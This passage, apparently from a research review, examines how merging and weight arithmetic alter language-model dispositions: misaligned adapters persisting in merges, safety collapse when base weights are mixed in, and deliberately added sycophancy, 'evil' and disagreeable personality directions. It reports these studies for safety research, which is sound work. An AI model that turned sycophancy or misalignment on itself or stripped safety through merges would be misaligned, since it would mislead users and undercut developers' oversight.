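In the merges described so far, the partner's weight change had the same size as the misaligned adapter's. Practitioners normally merge adapters without matching their sizes, and Zhou and Rodolà tried this too. With a mathematics adapter as the partner, narrow harm still outlasted broad misalignment at all five mixing weights they tested. With a strongly aligned retrieval adapter, a 10% share removed both harms completely.

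The size of the partner's change may explain part of this. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), Aharon, Glazer and Aharon measured the total size of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) for four public Llama 3.1 8B adapters. It was 16.6 for mathematics, 1.7 for code, 1.6 for medicine and 1.1 for general language tasks. If a developer merges the mathematics and medical adapters with shares of 10% and 90%, the mathematics adapter still contributes the larger change, 1.66 compared with 1.44.

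Size seems to matter for whole models as well. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights, one to sort medical prompts into four levels of harmfulness and the other to refuse harmful prompts that try to trick the model. They then merged all the weights equally, using four rules.

| Model | Harm level correct | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
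|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to recognise harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merged, plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merged, TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |

Refusal survived the merge almost intact, although only one ingredient had learned it, while the ability to judge harm collapsed. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the refusal model's weight change, which was four to five times as large in every layer. A disposition that only one ingredient has can therefore dominate an equal merge if its weight change is much larger, which is another way a single misaligned model can make the merged model misaligned.

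A follow-up by Choudhary and colleagues somewhat weakens the explanation that the skill was lost because the refusal model's weight changes were larger. They retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples instead of 262,000, to match the other model, which made large weight changes about 40 times rarer. The plain average still recognised only 10.5% of harm levels and refused 58.8% of harmful prompts. One merging rule, DARE-TIES, recognised 20.0% of harm levels, but refusals fell to 29.2%. If size were the only cause, the skill should have recovered much more. A model that must pick one of four labels may also be especially easy to disrupt. The clearest test would be to rescale the two changes to equal size before merging, which they didn't do.

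### An ability that no merge could recreate

A merged model can have behaviours that none of its source models had. Zhou and Rodolà examined such behaviours with activation oracles, adapters that read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. One adapter was trained to classify the activity, a second to answer questions about the other model's hidden instructions, and a third to do both. The test was to extract a secret word that another model had been trained to conceal, a task none of the three adapters had been trained on.

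On Qwen3-8B, the jointly trained adapter succeeded with secret words 23.7% of the time, and neither single-task adapter exceeded 9.5%. Merging those two adapters, under several rules and mixing weights, gave success rates between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge kept 84% of the joint adapter's skill at classification but only 53% of its success with secret words.

Geometry explains the ceiling, because every weighted sum αC + βL of two changes C and L lies in the plane they span and can get no closer to the jointly learned change J than that plane does. Zhou and Rodolà found the α and β that minimise ‖J − αC − βL‖². The best fit captured only 37% of J's squared length on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Gemma 2. Since √0.37 ≈ 0.61, J sits at an angle of about 53° to the plane on Qwen3-8B. Letting each module have its own α and β raised the captured share only to 40% and 33%.

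Adding the missing part alone to the base model had no effect. Adding it gradually to the best fit raised success almost linearly, from 9.7% to 23.7%. Training on two tasks together had taught the model something that neither separate change contained.

One test of secret words is weak evidence that this holds for dangerous abilities, though it would be reassuring if it did, because nobody could then assemble one from harmless parts. The merge that fits best in weights also doesn't necessarily fit best in behaviour. The result does show that an open dataset is not interchangeable with a merge of models trained on its pieces. A developer who trains specialists on separate parts of the data and merges them, as Cohere did, may get different dispositions from one who trains a single model on all of it.

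### How far the adapter results carry

Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters and kept the embeddings, normalisation layers and output layer fixed, whereas the Llama 3 and Command A merges covered whole models. The Gemma experiment shows that a skill held by one of the merged models can also disappear in a full merge, but it compared two safety skills and did not include a misaligned model. The harms may not fade in the same order in full merges.

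A language model judge assigned the scores. A second model from another developer agreed with it well on a blind sample of 621 answers (κ = 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). One person also rated 62 answers and agreed with the judge on 90%. With different thresholds for alignment and coherence, 19 to 22 of the 28 comparisons were significant, and there were still no reversals.

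The small number of questions is a bigger weakness. Each cell in the main comparison rests on about 1,400 answers, but to only eight questions. The intervals can show that the result would probably repeat with the same questions, but they are much weaker evidence about other questions. Zhou and Rodolà also wrote the financial questions themselves and advise readers to treat the medical results as the main evidence. The paper appeared at a workshop, where review is usually lighter than at a main conference, and its findings need independent replication before a developer relies on them.

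### Auditing the ingredients or the merged model

A developer could try to avoid these problems by checking each component before merging, but public adapters often fail even basic checks. Aharon and colleagues randomly sampled 80 public adapters and checked whether each matched the exact base model it claimed to fit and changed the weights by more than a trivial amount. Only six (7.5%) passed. Among the adapters that loaded, 66% had the wrong base model.

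These defects can also distort research on merging. When Aharon and colleagues included an adapter made for Llama 3 in a merge for Llama 3.1, adding the adapters together lowered the score on a test of school mathematics by 21.7 points. Without the faulty adapters, the score fell by 9.2 points. An experimenter who skipped the check would have attributed the whole drop to the merging method, although most of it came from one mismatched adapter.

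The two checks establish only that an adapter matches its description and has some effect. An adapter can pass both and still contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, as Aharon and colleagues note. Even a full safety test of every ingredient wouldn't show how the merged model behaves. The Gemma model that could judge harm lost that skill in the merge, and the medical adapter's broad misalignment depended on whether its partner shared it. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that an audit of one ingredient applies to the merged model only if the other ingredients already share the audited behaviour.

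A general safety test of the merged model can miss the remains of a narrow harm, because the tester doesn't know which field to ask about. The most informative audit would find out what each ingredient was trained on, then question the merged model in each of those fields. For the medical adapter, a few hundred medical questions would be enough to expose a 22% rate of harmful answers, but an outsider who doesn't know that the merge included a medical adapter has no particular reason to ask them.

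### Repairs during and after merging

Some researchers use merging itself to restore safety. Djuhera and colleagues designed SafeMERGE for models that became less safe during ordinary fine-tuning. It works layer by layer:

1. The developer trains a second, safe adapter on a small public set of harmful prompts paired with safe replies.
2. For each layer, the developer subtracts the weights of an unaligned model, such as the base, from those of its aligned version. The difference V represents what safety training changed.
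3. The method projects the fine-tuned change ΔW onto V and computes the cosine similarity between ΔW and its projection. A value near 1 means that the change stays close to the directions of safety training.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the method averages that layer's change with the safe adapter's. It leaves the other layers alone.

After mathematics training, the Llama assistant's rate of harmful responses had risen to 28.3%. SafeMERGE reduced it to 8.8%, lower than before any fine-tuning, by merging 29 layers. The model's mathematics score was 78.50%, compared with 78.24% before the merge.

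Roy and colleagues propose AlignMerge, which builds the protection into the merge instead of adding it afterwards. It looks for a merged model close to all the experts, but penalizes movement in directions where safety is sensitive to change, and adds another penalty if an overall alignment score falls below a set level. In their illustration, the same movement is penalized nine times as much along a direction with a sensitivity of 9 as along one with a sensitivity of 1. Across five model families, they report better alignment scores than with several other merging methods, including SafeMERGE, and skills at least equal to the best expert's.

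One of those alignment scores is the Alignment Quality Index, which measures how cleanly a model's internal activity separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. AlignMerge also optimizes for this index during merging, so a high score is partly a result of that. The improvements in toxicity and in ratings given by a language model are better evidence. SafeMERGE was tested on two general sets of harmful prompts, which, like other broad safety tests, could miss a harm confined to one field.

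## Setting the balance between values by the mixing weights

SafeMERGE and AlignMerge use merging to protect one value, safety, but merging can also set the balance between several values. Developers usually change this balance by changing the training data or the reward. To make an assistant more cautious, for example, they add cautious examples or give caution more weight in the reward, then train again. A developer who already has one model trained for caution and another for helpfulness can instead set the balance after training by choosing the mixing weight.

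### Rewarded soups

Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, developed this approach because people want different things from an assistant, and a single reward settles the trade-off before training begins. The standard alternative, multi-objective reinforcement learning, trains a separate model on μR₁ + (1 − μ)R₂ for each balance μ between two rewards, so covering many preferences takes many runs. A rewarded soup needs only one run per reward:

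1. Starting from one fine-tuned model, the developer trains one copy to maximise R₁ and another to maximise R₂.
2. The developer averages the two sets of weights, θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, for a range of values of λ.
3. The developer tries these mixtures on held-out prompts and keeps the one that best fits the user's preference.

A simple case shows why a share of the weights can do the work of a share of the reward. Take a model with a single weight θ, and suppose that each reward falls with the squared distance from its own best value: R₁ = c₁ − ½h₁(θ − θ₁)² and R₂ = c₂ − ½h₂(θ − θ₂)². Training on the mixed reward ends where its slope is zero, which is at

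θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, with λ = μh₁ / [μh₁ + (1 − μ)h₂].

If the two rewards are equally sensitive (h₁ = h₂), then λ = μ, and merging gives the same model as training on the mixed reward. If R₁ is four times as sensitive as R₂, an equal mix of the two rewards corresponds to λ = 0.8. In a real network this ratio varies from weight to weight, so no single λ exactly reproduces the result of training on the mixed reward. Ramé and colleagues prove that merging comes close to optimal for quadratic rewards of a similar kind when the weights stay near one another.

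In the same case, the merged model's R₁ falls short of its maximum by (1 − λ)² times the gap between the two models' R₁ scores. An equal merge therefore loses only a quarter of the gap on each reward, whereas linear interpolation between the two scores would lose half. Ramé and colleagues adopt a weaker version of this as a working hypothesis, that the merged model should score at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of its ingredients' scores.

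They tested it on Meta's original LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, trained to summarise news articles. One reward model favoured complete summaries and the other factual ones. The merges of the two specialists traced a curve above the straight line between them, and the curve passed through the point reached by training on the average of the two rewards. They also compared this curve with one from several multi-objective training runs, measuring the area between each curve and an ideal point, where smaller is better. Merging needed only two training runs and did about as well. It was worse on news summaries (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on summaries of Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

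Their other experiments include a simulated humanoid that learns to walk. One copy was rewarded only for speed, while the other was also penalised for large movements, so the first learned a risky gait and the second a cautious one. Merging the two copies produced gaits in between, though training on the mixed reward did slightly better.

The reward models are only proxies for what people want, and the theory covers only preferences that are a weighted sum of the rewards. A rule such as "never state a falsehood, however helpful it would be" isn't a weighted sum of honesty and helpfulness. Ramé and colleagues argue that choosing the balance after training is more transparent because people can see the options first, but that holds only if someone publishes the curve. A developer who traces the curve privately and releases one point on it makes the choice harder to see, because it no longer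 appears in the data or the reward.

### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, directly compared the two ways of setting a balance. They started from two finished assistants, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and Mistral with 7 billion, and used ten public preference datasets, most of them labelled by GPT-4. They sorted the datasets into five groups: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness with honesty, and helpfulness with harmlessness.

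To mix data, they trained one model with DPO on a blend of all the groups. They tried three ways of choosing the blend: rules of thumb, a reward model that scores each example on several qualities, and Hummer, a measure of how much datasets conflict. To merge, they trained a separate model on each of the five groups, then combined the models using 12 existing methods and one of their own, RESM.

The table gives selected results, with Llama's score before the slash and Mistral's after it. Helpfulness is the average of eight tests, mainly of mathematics, knowledge and coding. Honesty is the score on a test of made-up facts. Salad-Bench tests safety, and OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses harmless prompts. Higher scores are better on every measure.

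| | Helpfulness | Honesty | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assistant | 58.8 / 41.7 | 53.5 / 62.2 | 91.2 / 78.1 | 27.0 / 74.7 |
| Best data mixture (Hummer) | 60.1 / 42.5 | 55.6 / 62.1 | 92.1 / 81.9 | 50.1 / 75.3 |
| Plain average of weights | 59.6 / 42.4 | 57.8 / 60.6 | 91.7 / 81.5 | 41.5 / 72.9 |
| Rewarded soup | 59.9 / 42.2 | 57.6 / 60.7 | 90.9 / 81.4 | 50.1 / 72.5 |
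| TSVM, the best existing merge | 59.3 / 43.0 | 56.2 / 61.1 | 89.4 / 83.3 | 67.8 / 78.5 |
| RESM | 59.6 / 43.2 | 58.2 / 61.5 | 89.9 / 84.3 | 69.3 / 80.3 |

Yang and colleagues rank the methods by their average relative gain on the three values. By their reported averages, the best data mixture improved Llama by 10.2%, and only three of the 12 existing merging methods beat it. Recalculated from the mixture's individual scores, the gain is 8.8%, and six of the 12 methods beat it. On Mistral, three of the 12 beat the best mixture. TSVM and Breadcrumbs Ties beat it on both models, though Breadcrumbs Ties led by only 0.01 points on Mistral. TSVM splits each layer's weight change into its main directions and reduces the overlap between models before adding the changes together.

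Neither data mixing nor merging did best on every value. Data mixing kept Llama the most helpful and preserved Mistral's honesty, which every merging method lowered. Merging did better on Llama's honesty, and two merging methods, TSVM and RESM, did much better on needless refusals. The choice of merging method mattered more than the choice between merging and mixing, since the gains from merging on Llama ranged from 0.5% to 13.0%.

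The ranking also depends heavily on OR-Bench. The Llama assistant started with a very low score there, so any improvement looks large in relative terms. RESM raised Llama's combined "harmlessness" score by 35%, but its Salad-Bench score fell by more than a point, and the whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless prompts. That helps users, but it doesn't show that the model is less likely to give harmful help. Differences in scale also distort the helpfulness average. MT-Bench, its only test of conversation, is scored out of 10 while the other seven tests are scored out of 100, so conversation barely affects the average.

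On OR-Bench, which tests for needless refusals, the five Llama ingredient models scored from 22.0 for the honesty model to 58.9 for the model trained on helpfulness with harmlessness. Their mean score was 38.1, and the plain average of their weights scored 41.5. On Mistral, the mean was 74.9 and the plain average of the weights scored 72.9. Averaging the weights therefore came close to averaging the scores, and a developer could probably have put Llama almost anywhere in that 37-point range by changing the mixing weights. The rewarded soup, also a weighted average, scored 8.6 points above the plain average on Llama, probably because of its mixing weights.

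The TSVM merge scored 67.8, higher than any of its ingredients. A likely reason is that TSVM adds the weight changes instead of averaging them, so the merged model can move further from the starting assistant than any ingredient did. With rules of this kind, the merged model's score can fall outside the range of its ingredients' scores.

### Reinforcement learning in five domains

Data mixing and merging are also alternatives in reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the stage in which many recent models learn to reason. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares the two on Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion weights. After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained five specialist models, one each for mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. They also trained a single model on all five datasets at once.

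On nine benchmarks, the fine-tuned starting model averaged 48.0, the model trained on mixed data 61.2, a TIES merge of the specialists 61.0, and a plain average of their weights 53.7. The plain average did worst on skills that only one specialist had learned. The instruction specialist had raised the score on IFBench, a test of precise instructions, from 38.4 to 59.5, and the plain average kept about a tenth of that gain. This fits the earlier derivation, in which an equal average of five models keeps a fifth of whatever only one of them learned.

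The paper's main finding is that mixed training matches merging with 58.3% of the GPU hours. The merged model in that comparison was distilled, meaning that the researchers trained a new model to imitate the five specialists, which took extra computing. Merging the weights directly adds almost no computing, and compared with that method, mixed training needs 64% of the hours. With roughly equal amounts of training, 200 steps for each specialist and 1,000 for the mixed model, mixed training beat merging by 4.2 points.

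None of the benchmarks measures refusals, honesty or harmlessness. A further test, which comes closer to measuring a disposition, showed each model its own reasoning without the final answer and asked whether the reasoning was sufficient to support a correct one. The starting model's verdicts scored 83.3 on average, the merged model's 82.3 and the mixed-data model's 58.1. The merged and mixed-data models had practically the same benchmark average but differed by 24 points in how well they judged their own work. Part of the gap could be an artefact, because the researchers counted any reply without a readable verdict as "insufficient", and because each model judged its own answers rather than a shared set.

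Anyone with the mixed dataset can work out that mathematics makes up 25% of its examples and tool use 12%, but the same five datasets contain no record of how heavily each was weighted in a merge.

### Between a base model and its aligned version

A developer can set a balance this way without several specialist models. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, by Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, reports merges of a pretrained base model with the fully post-trained assistant made from it, where λ is the assistant's share.

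Their main interest is calibration, which they measure with expected calibration error (ECE). The method sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

A model that is 90% confident in every answer but right 40% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.5. Post-training made the Gemma 3 models overconfident in roughly this way. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, their average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% while their accuracy changed little.

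The table shows results for the version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. ToxiGen tests toxicity, and higher scores are safer. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, so lower scores are safer.

| Assistant's share λ | MMLU-Pro | ECE on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
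| 0 (base model) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.22 | 40.7 | 43.3 | 58.6 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 (assistant) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

At λ = 0.4, the merged model is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent and has less than half the assistant's calibration error. Gains are larger for bigger models. With an equal mix, the accuracy of the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 rises from 47.8% to 51.9%, and its calibration error falls from 0.48 to 0.22. Hu and colleagues call mixtures that beat the assistant on both accuracy and calibration "sweet spots".

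These two measures leave out instruction following, which is much worse at the sweet spot. At λ = 0.4, the 12-billion-weight model follows only 41% of IFEval's instructions, against 77% for the assistant. Few developers would accept that drop in an assistant to gain four points on a knowledge test.

Some of the gains from merging relate more closely to values. SimBench tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers that groups of people give, including to moral dilemmas. The best merge scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the assistant and 7.7 for the base model. Post-training seems to narrow the range of answers a model treats as plausible, and mixing in the base weights widens it again. That may be useful for describing what people think, but less useful where the developer wanted one firm answer.

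### The "safety floor"

The toxicity results are much worse than the calibration results. A mixture of 90% Gemma assistant and 10% base model scored 28 points lower on ToxiGen than the assistant alone, and at λ = 0.5 and below the mixture was no safer than the base model. For Qwen2.5 7B, the same 10% lowered the score from 82.8 to 58.1, below the base model's 60.3.

Hu and colleagues call the base model a "safety floor" because they hold that any merge of it with its assistant is "inherently at least as safe", but they don't derive this claim. It would follow if safety obeyed the working hypothesis from rewarded soups, that a merged model scores at least as high as the weighted average of its parents, since that average can't be lower than the worse parent's score. But Ramé and colleagues tested the hypothesis on rewards that their models were trained to maximise, and the ToxiGen scores contradict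 it. At an equal mix, the merged Gemma model scored 43.3, below its parents' weighted average of 64.8.

The floor itself fails in the same results. All nine Qwen merges scored lower on ToxiGen than the base model, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. On WMDP, 15 of the 18 Gemma and Qwen merges answered hazardous questions more accurately than their base models, by up to 2.6 points for Gemma and 1.7 for Qwen. Hu and colleagues describe the WMDP scores as stable, and the differences are small enough that noise could explain some of them. But gains are also to be expected, because WMDP tests knowledge and the merges do better on knowledge tests. Qwen's WMDP score peaked at λ = 0.7, as did its MMLU-Pro score. The accuracy gain that makes these merges attractive seems to extend to dangerous subjects.

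Even if the floor held, it would only show that publishing the merged weights adds little to the risk from people who could download the base model anyway. Users compare a released assistant with other assistants, and by that standard the 0.9 merge of Gemma is much less safe. The argument also depends on the base model being public, so it doesn't apply to a company that sells access to a merged model but never releases its base. Hu and colleagues limit their claim to openly available models and advise developers to run thorough safety tests on any merge they plan to use.

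ToxiGen may also be a poor measure here. The base Gemma model and its merges at λ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 all scored exactly 43.2, and models with different weights rarely agree to a tenth of a point unless they give the same answer to nearly every item. If these models did that, their scores reflect a failure to engage with the test and are weak evidence of how toxic the models are.

### How much a tenth of the weights changes

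For each test, the effect of post-training is the difference between the assistant's score and the base model's. The next table shows the share of that effect that remains when the assistant makes up 90% of the merge. A value below zero means the merged model scored worse than the base model.

| Test | Gemma 3, 12 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 98% | 65% | 48% |
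| Hard mathematics (MATH, level 5) | 98% | 50% | 67% |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 35% | −10% | Not reported |

A linear relationship would leave 90% in every cell, and the quadratic case above would leave 99%. Gemma's skill scores fit the quadratic prediction well, but its toxicity score is far from both figures. Even within one model, the same mixing weight barely affects one test score and drastically changes another.

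Most of the damage on Qwen and Llama occurs between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1, where the paper has no merges, so its cause is uncertain. A sudden drop on several tests at once could mean that post-training is fragile, or that the merged models ran with a different prompt format from the official assistants, which would lower their scores for reasons unrelated to the weights. Merges at 0.95 and 0.98, run in the same way as the assistants, would help distinguish these explanations.

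These figures are directly relevant to SmolLM3, in which a mid-training checkpoint also had a share of 0.1. That checkpoint had learned from far less assistant data than the finished soup, and Hugging Face reported no refusal or toxicity test of the merge. A developer who judged the 0.9 merge of Gemma by skills alone would see a gain of 1.6 points on MMLU-Pro, better calibration, and losses of about one point on mathematics and instruction following. Adopting the merge would look like an easy decision, but those scores would not reveal the 28-point fall on ToxiGen.

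## Adding and subtracting character traits in the weights

Mixing a little of the base model into the Gemma assistant lowered its ToxiGen score, although nobody had trained it to be more toxic. Two other studies changed a trait on purpose. The researchers fine-tuned a model to show the trait, isolated the weight change responsible, and added that change to a model or subtracted it. Their results are the most direct evidence that arithmetic on weights can alter how an assistant treats people.

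### Contrastive weight steering

In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger (2026) isolate a trait, such as sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users and agree with them), by training two models in opposite directions.

1. The researchers give a model a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that asks for sycophantic behaviour, and collect its answers to simple questions. They do the same with a prompt that asks for the opposite.
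2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on the first set of answers and another copy on the second. They leave out the system prompts, so each copy learns to behave that way without instructions.
3. They subtract the second copy's weights from the first's.
4. They add the result to the original model, or remove it, at a chosen strength k.

If θ is the original model and θ₊ and θ₋ are the two copies, then

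w = (θ₊ − θ) − (θ₋ − θ) = θ₊ − θ₋, and θ_steered = θ + k·w.

A positive k makes the model more sycophantic and a negative k makes it less so. The table shows an example with three invented weights and k = −1.5.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model θ | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Sycophantic copy θ₊ | 0.46 | −0.07 | 0.25 |
| Opposite copy θ₋ | 0.42 | −0.07 | 0.29 |
| Direction w = θ₊ − θ₋ | +0.04 | 0 | −0.04 |
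| Steered model θ − 1.5w | 0.34 | −0.10 | 0.31 |
| Removing 1.5 times the sycophantic copy's change | 0.31 | −0.145 | 0.25 |

Both copies raised weight 2 by 0.03, presumably because their training data had something in common, such as short answers to simple questions. The contrast cancels this shared change, so weight 2 is left unchanged. The last row shows the simpler method of subtracting only the sycophantic copy's change, which also removes whatever that copy learned about answering simple questions.

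Suppose two copies of a model start from weights θ and change by c + t and c − t, where c is the change they share and t is the trait. As derived earlier, their average is θ + c, so the trait cancels out. Subtracting the second copy from the first gives 2t, which contains only the trait.

The steered model is also a merge in the sense used so far, because its formula, θ + kθ₊ − kθ₋, is a weighted sum of three models with mixing weights that add up to 1. It is unusual only in that one mixing weight is negative, so the result can lie outside the range of the three models.

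### Effects on sycophancy, misalignment and refusals

Fierro and Roger compared their method with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. They fitted both methods to the same narrow data and tested them on very different questions.

- **Sycophancy.** Activation steering was surprisingly weak on these more distant questions. Weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of an answer as well as its tone.
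- **Sycophancy learned by accident.** The researchers fine-tuned a model on problems about greatest common divisors in which the user suggests an answer. The user was always right in training and always wrong in the test, so a model could do well in training by agreeing. Subtracting the sycophancy direction afterwards reduced the habit and kept the improvement on the task.
- **Induced misalignment.** Adding an "evil" direction changed the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about ethical and unethical actions. Activation steering carried over less well when the model had to answer directly. When the model reasoned first, it also produced more cases in which the reasoning and the final answer disagreed.
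- **Lost refusals.** Training a model never to refuse school mathematics problems made it refuse too little elsewhere. The researchers built a refusal direction from a few blatantly harmful requests and tested it on harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems. Weight steering restored refusals, and activation steering from the same data did not. Simply adding the refusal examples to the fine-tuning data also worked surprisingly well.

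Given the last result, a developer who still has the training pipeline may not need weight arithmetic.

Changing traits this way is practical only if the side effects are tolerable, because a large enough k will break a model. Fierro and Roger found that weight steering could push a trait further than activation steering before general ability declined. But they measured ability only with narrow multiple-choice tests, which would miss a decline in skills such as long-form writing or coding. They also compared weight steering with only one activation method, persona vectors, and did not tune either method extensively.

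Other work supports the finding that activation steering is unreliable for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, extracted a sycophancy vector from each of three open models and scored the steered answers to 20 prompts for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding the vector raised SmolLM3's score from 23.0 to 49.5 and Tülu 3's from 21.5 to 41.8, but Olmo 3's only from 27.2 to 28.0. Subtracting it lowered the scores by 5 to 11 points, and only the drop for Olmo 3 was clearly larger than the noise. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a similar failure for giving in when a user pushes back.

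The difference plausibly arises because activation steering adds the same vector for every input, while the effect of a weight edit varies with the input. If a layer computes Wh from its input h, steering changes the output to Wh + v, and editing the weights changes it to (W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔWh. Because ΔWh depends on h, the edit can change behaviour strongly in some contexts and hardly at all in others. Adding v is the special case of a weight update in which only the layer's constant term changes. Xu, Wu and colleagues therefore treat both methods as weight updates in *Why Steering Works*, and note that researchers usually study them separately, which makes them hard to compare.

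There is little independent evidence on weight steering. A reader of Fierro and Roger's online post trained the two adapters on a model with 0.6 billion weights and reported that the effect grew steadily with steering strength and that the answers stayed coherent. The reader also made a rough comparison of methods for making a model defer less to authority. Weight steering scored 19.0 and an engineered prompt scored 17.4, but eight methods that steer activations did better than both. Some of these scores came from separate runs, so the ranking is weak evidence.

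### Personality vectors

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, apply the same idea to the Big Five, the five traits that psychologists commonly use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) on dialogues that show a high or low level of one trait, with 10,000 dialogues for each of the ten conditions. Each fine-tune took about 40 minutes on two GPUs. Subtracting the starting assistant's weights gave ten personality vectors, φ, which they added back at a strength α:

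θ′ = θ + α·φ.

In an interview, each model answered the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. Ten people rated 400 of the same answers, and their ratings correlated strongly with GPT-4o's (r = 0.92). A second measure counted features of word choice in 300-word self-descriptions. The interview prompt told the models to imagine being a real person, so the scores describe a role the model plays and may not predict how it behaves when helping users with ordinary tasks.

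The table gives Llama's interview scores.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned for a high level | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| Starting assistant | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Fine-tuned for a low level | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
| High-level vector subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
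| Low-level vector subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

**Traits grew smoothly with vector strength.** Sun and colleagues tried 20 strengths (α) from 0.1 to 2.0 for each vector, and trait scores correlated with α at above 0.9. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 for a method that adjusts individual neurons. The trait kept growing past α = 1, which applies the full fine-tune. A low-agreeableness model at α = 1 wrote that it cared only about people who could help it reach its goal, and at α = 2 it called the reader a pawn and trash. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, stayed stable over the whole range, so that test did not detect the change in character.

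**Combining traits worked less well.** When Sun and colleagues added five vectors at once, the average correlation between intended strength and measured trait fell to 0.58. Using DARE to drop half of each vector's entries raised it to 0.65. A prompt listing adjectives for the desired personality reached 0.83. Instruction following got worse once the five strengths added up to more than 2, so the researchers kept each one at 0.4 or below. This narrow range probably explains some of the lower correlation, because small differences in strength are harder to distinguish from noise.

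**Subtracting did not reliably produce the opposite trait.** Removing a high-level vector lowered the score for all five traits, as expected. Sun and colleagues write that removing a low-level vector raised the scores, but their table shows that it lowered all five. On average, removing a high-level vector lowered scores by 1.44 points and removing a low-level one lowered them by 0.55, so much of the drop did not depend on the vector's direction. The models had also begun to answer with disclaimers about being an AI without feelings, which an interviewer would naturally score low.

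This happens because the vectors overlap. All ten had cosine similarities above 0.3 with one another, even those for opposite levels of the same trait. If two opposites differed only in the sign of the trait part, a similarity of 0.3 would mean that the shared part made up 65% of each vector's squared length. Subtracting one vector therefore mostly removes a general conversational style. Fierro and Roger's contrast should avoid this problem, and Sun and colleagues could test that with their ten vectors by steering with φ_high − φ_low.

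**The vectors also worked in other models built on the same Llama assistant.** Sun and colleagues added them to models that play characters, a Korean model, a Chinese model and one that interprets images. A Beethoven character's extraversion rose from 2.4 to 3.9, and it stopped describing itself as shy. In the Korean model, the high-extraversion vector raised the score from 3.15 to 4.44, but the low-extraversion vector lowered it only to 3.00. These merges gave the personality vector a strength of 1.4 and kept only 60% of the change that had made the model Korean or Beethoven-like, so they are better evidence that a trait can override a model's specialism than that it can be added without weakening it. The experiments didn't test models with different starting weights, where the arithmetic probably wouldn't work.

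### Intended and incidental change

Both studies support the claim that someone who wants to change a trait can do so by editing weights. They don't establish that an ordinary merge, made to raise benchmark scores, changes traits by a similar amount. For a small change in the weights, the shift in a trait is roughly

Δtrait ≈ g · Δθ,

where g lists how sensitive the trait is to each weight. A merge moves the weights by Σλᵢτᵢ, where τᵢ is the weight difference of ingredient i, so it shifts the trait by about Σλᵢ(g·τᵢ). Researchers who steer a trait build Δθ so that it lines up with g, and then raise the strength until the trait moves. When a developer merges a mathematics specialist with a coding specialist, nobody has arranged for τ to line up with sycophancy, and nobody has checked that it doesn't.

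Yang, Zehr and colleagues also added random vectors of the same size as their sycophancy vector to the models' activity, and these had no effect beyond noise. So how much a merge changes a given trait depends heavily on its direction, and its size is a poor guide. But post-training data are far from random with respect to sycophancy, since they consist of answers written to please somebody.

To connect the two claims, researchers could take a merge made for ordinary reasons and run the same trait tests on the merged model and on every model or checkpoint that went into it. They would also need a few training runs that differ only in their random seed, to measure how much the trait varies anyway. They could then build a contrastive vector for the same trait and find the strength k that changes the trait as much as the merge did. This would put incidental and intended changes on one scale.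 A developer might learn, for example, that a merge made for coding had the same effect as steering towards flattery at k = 0.2.

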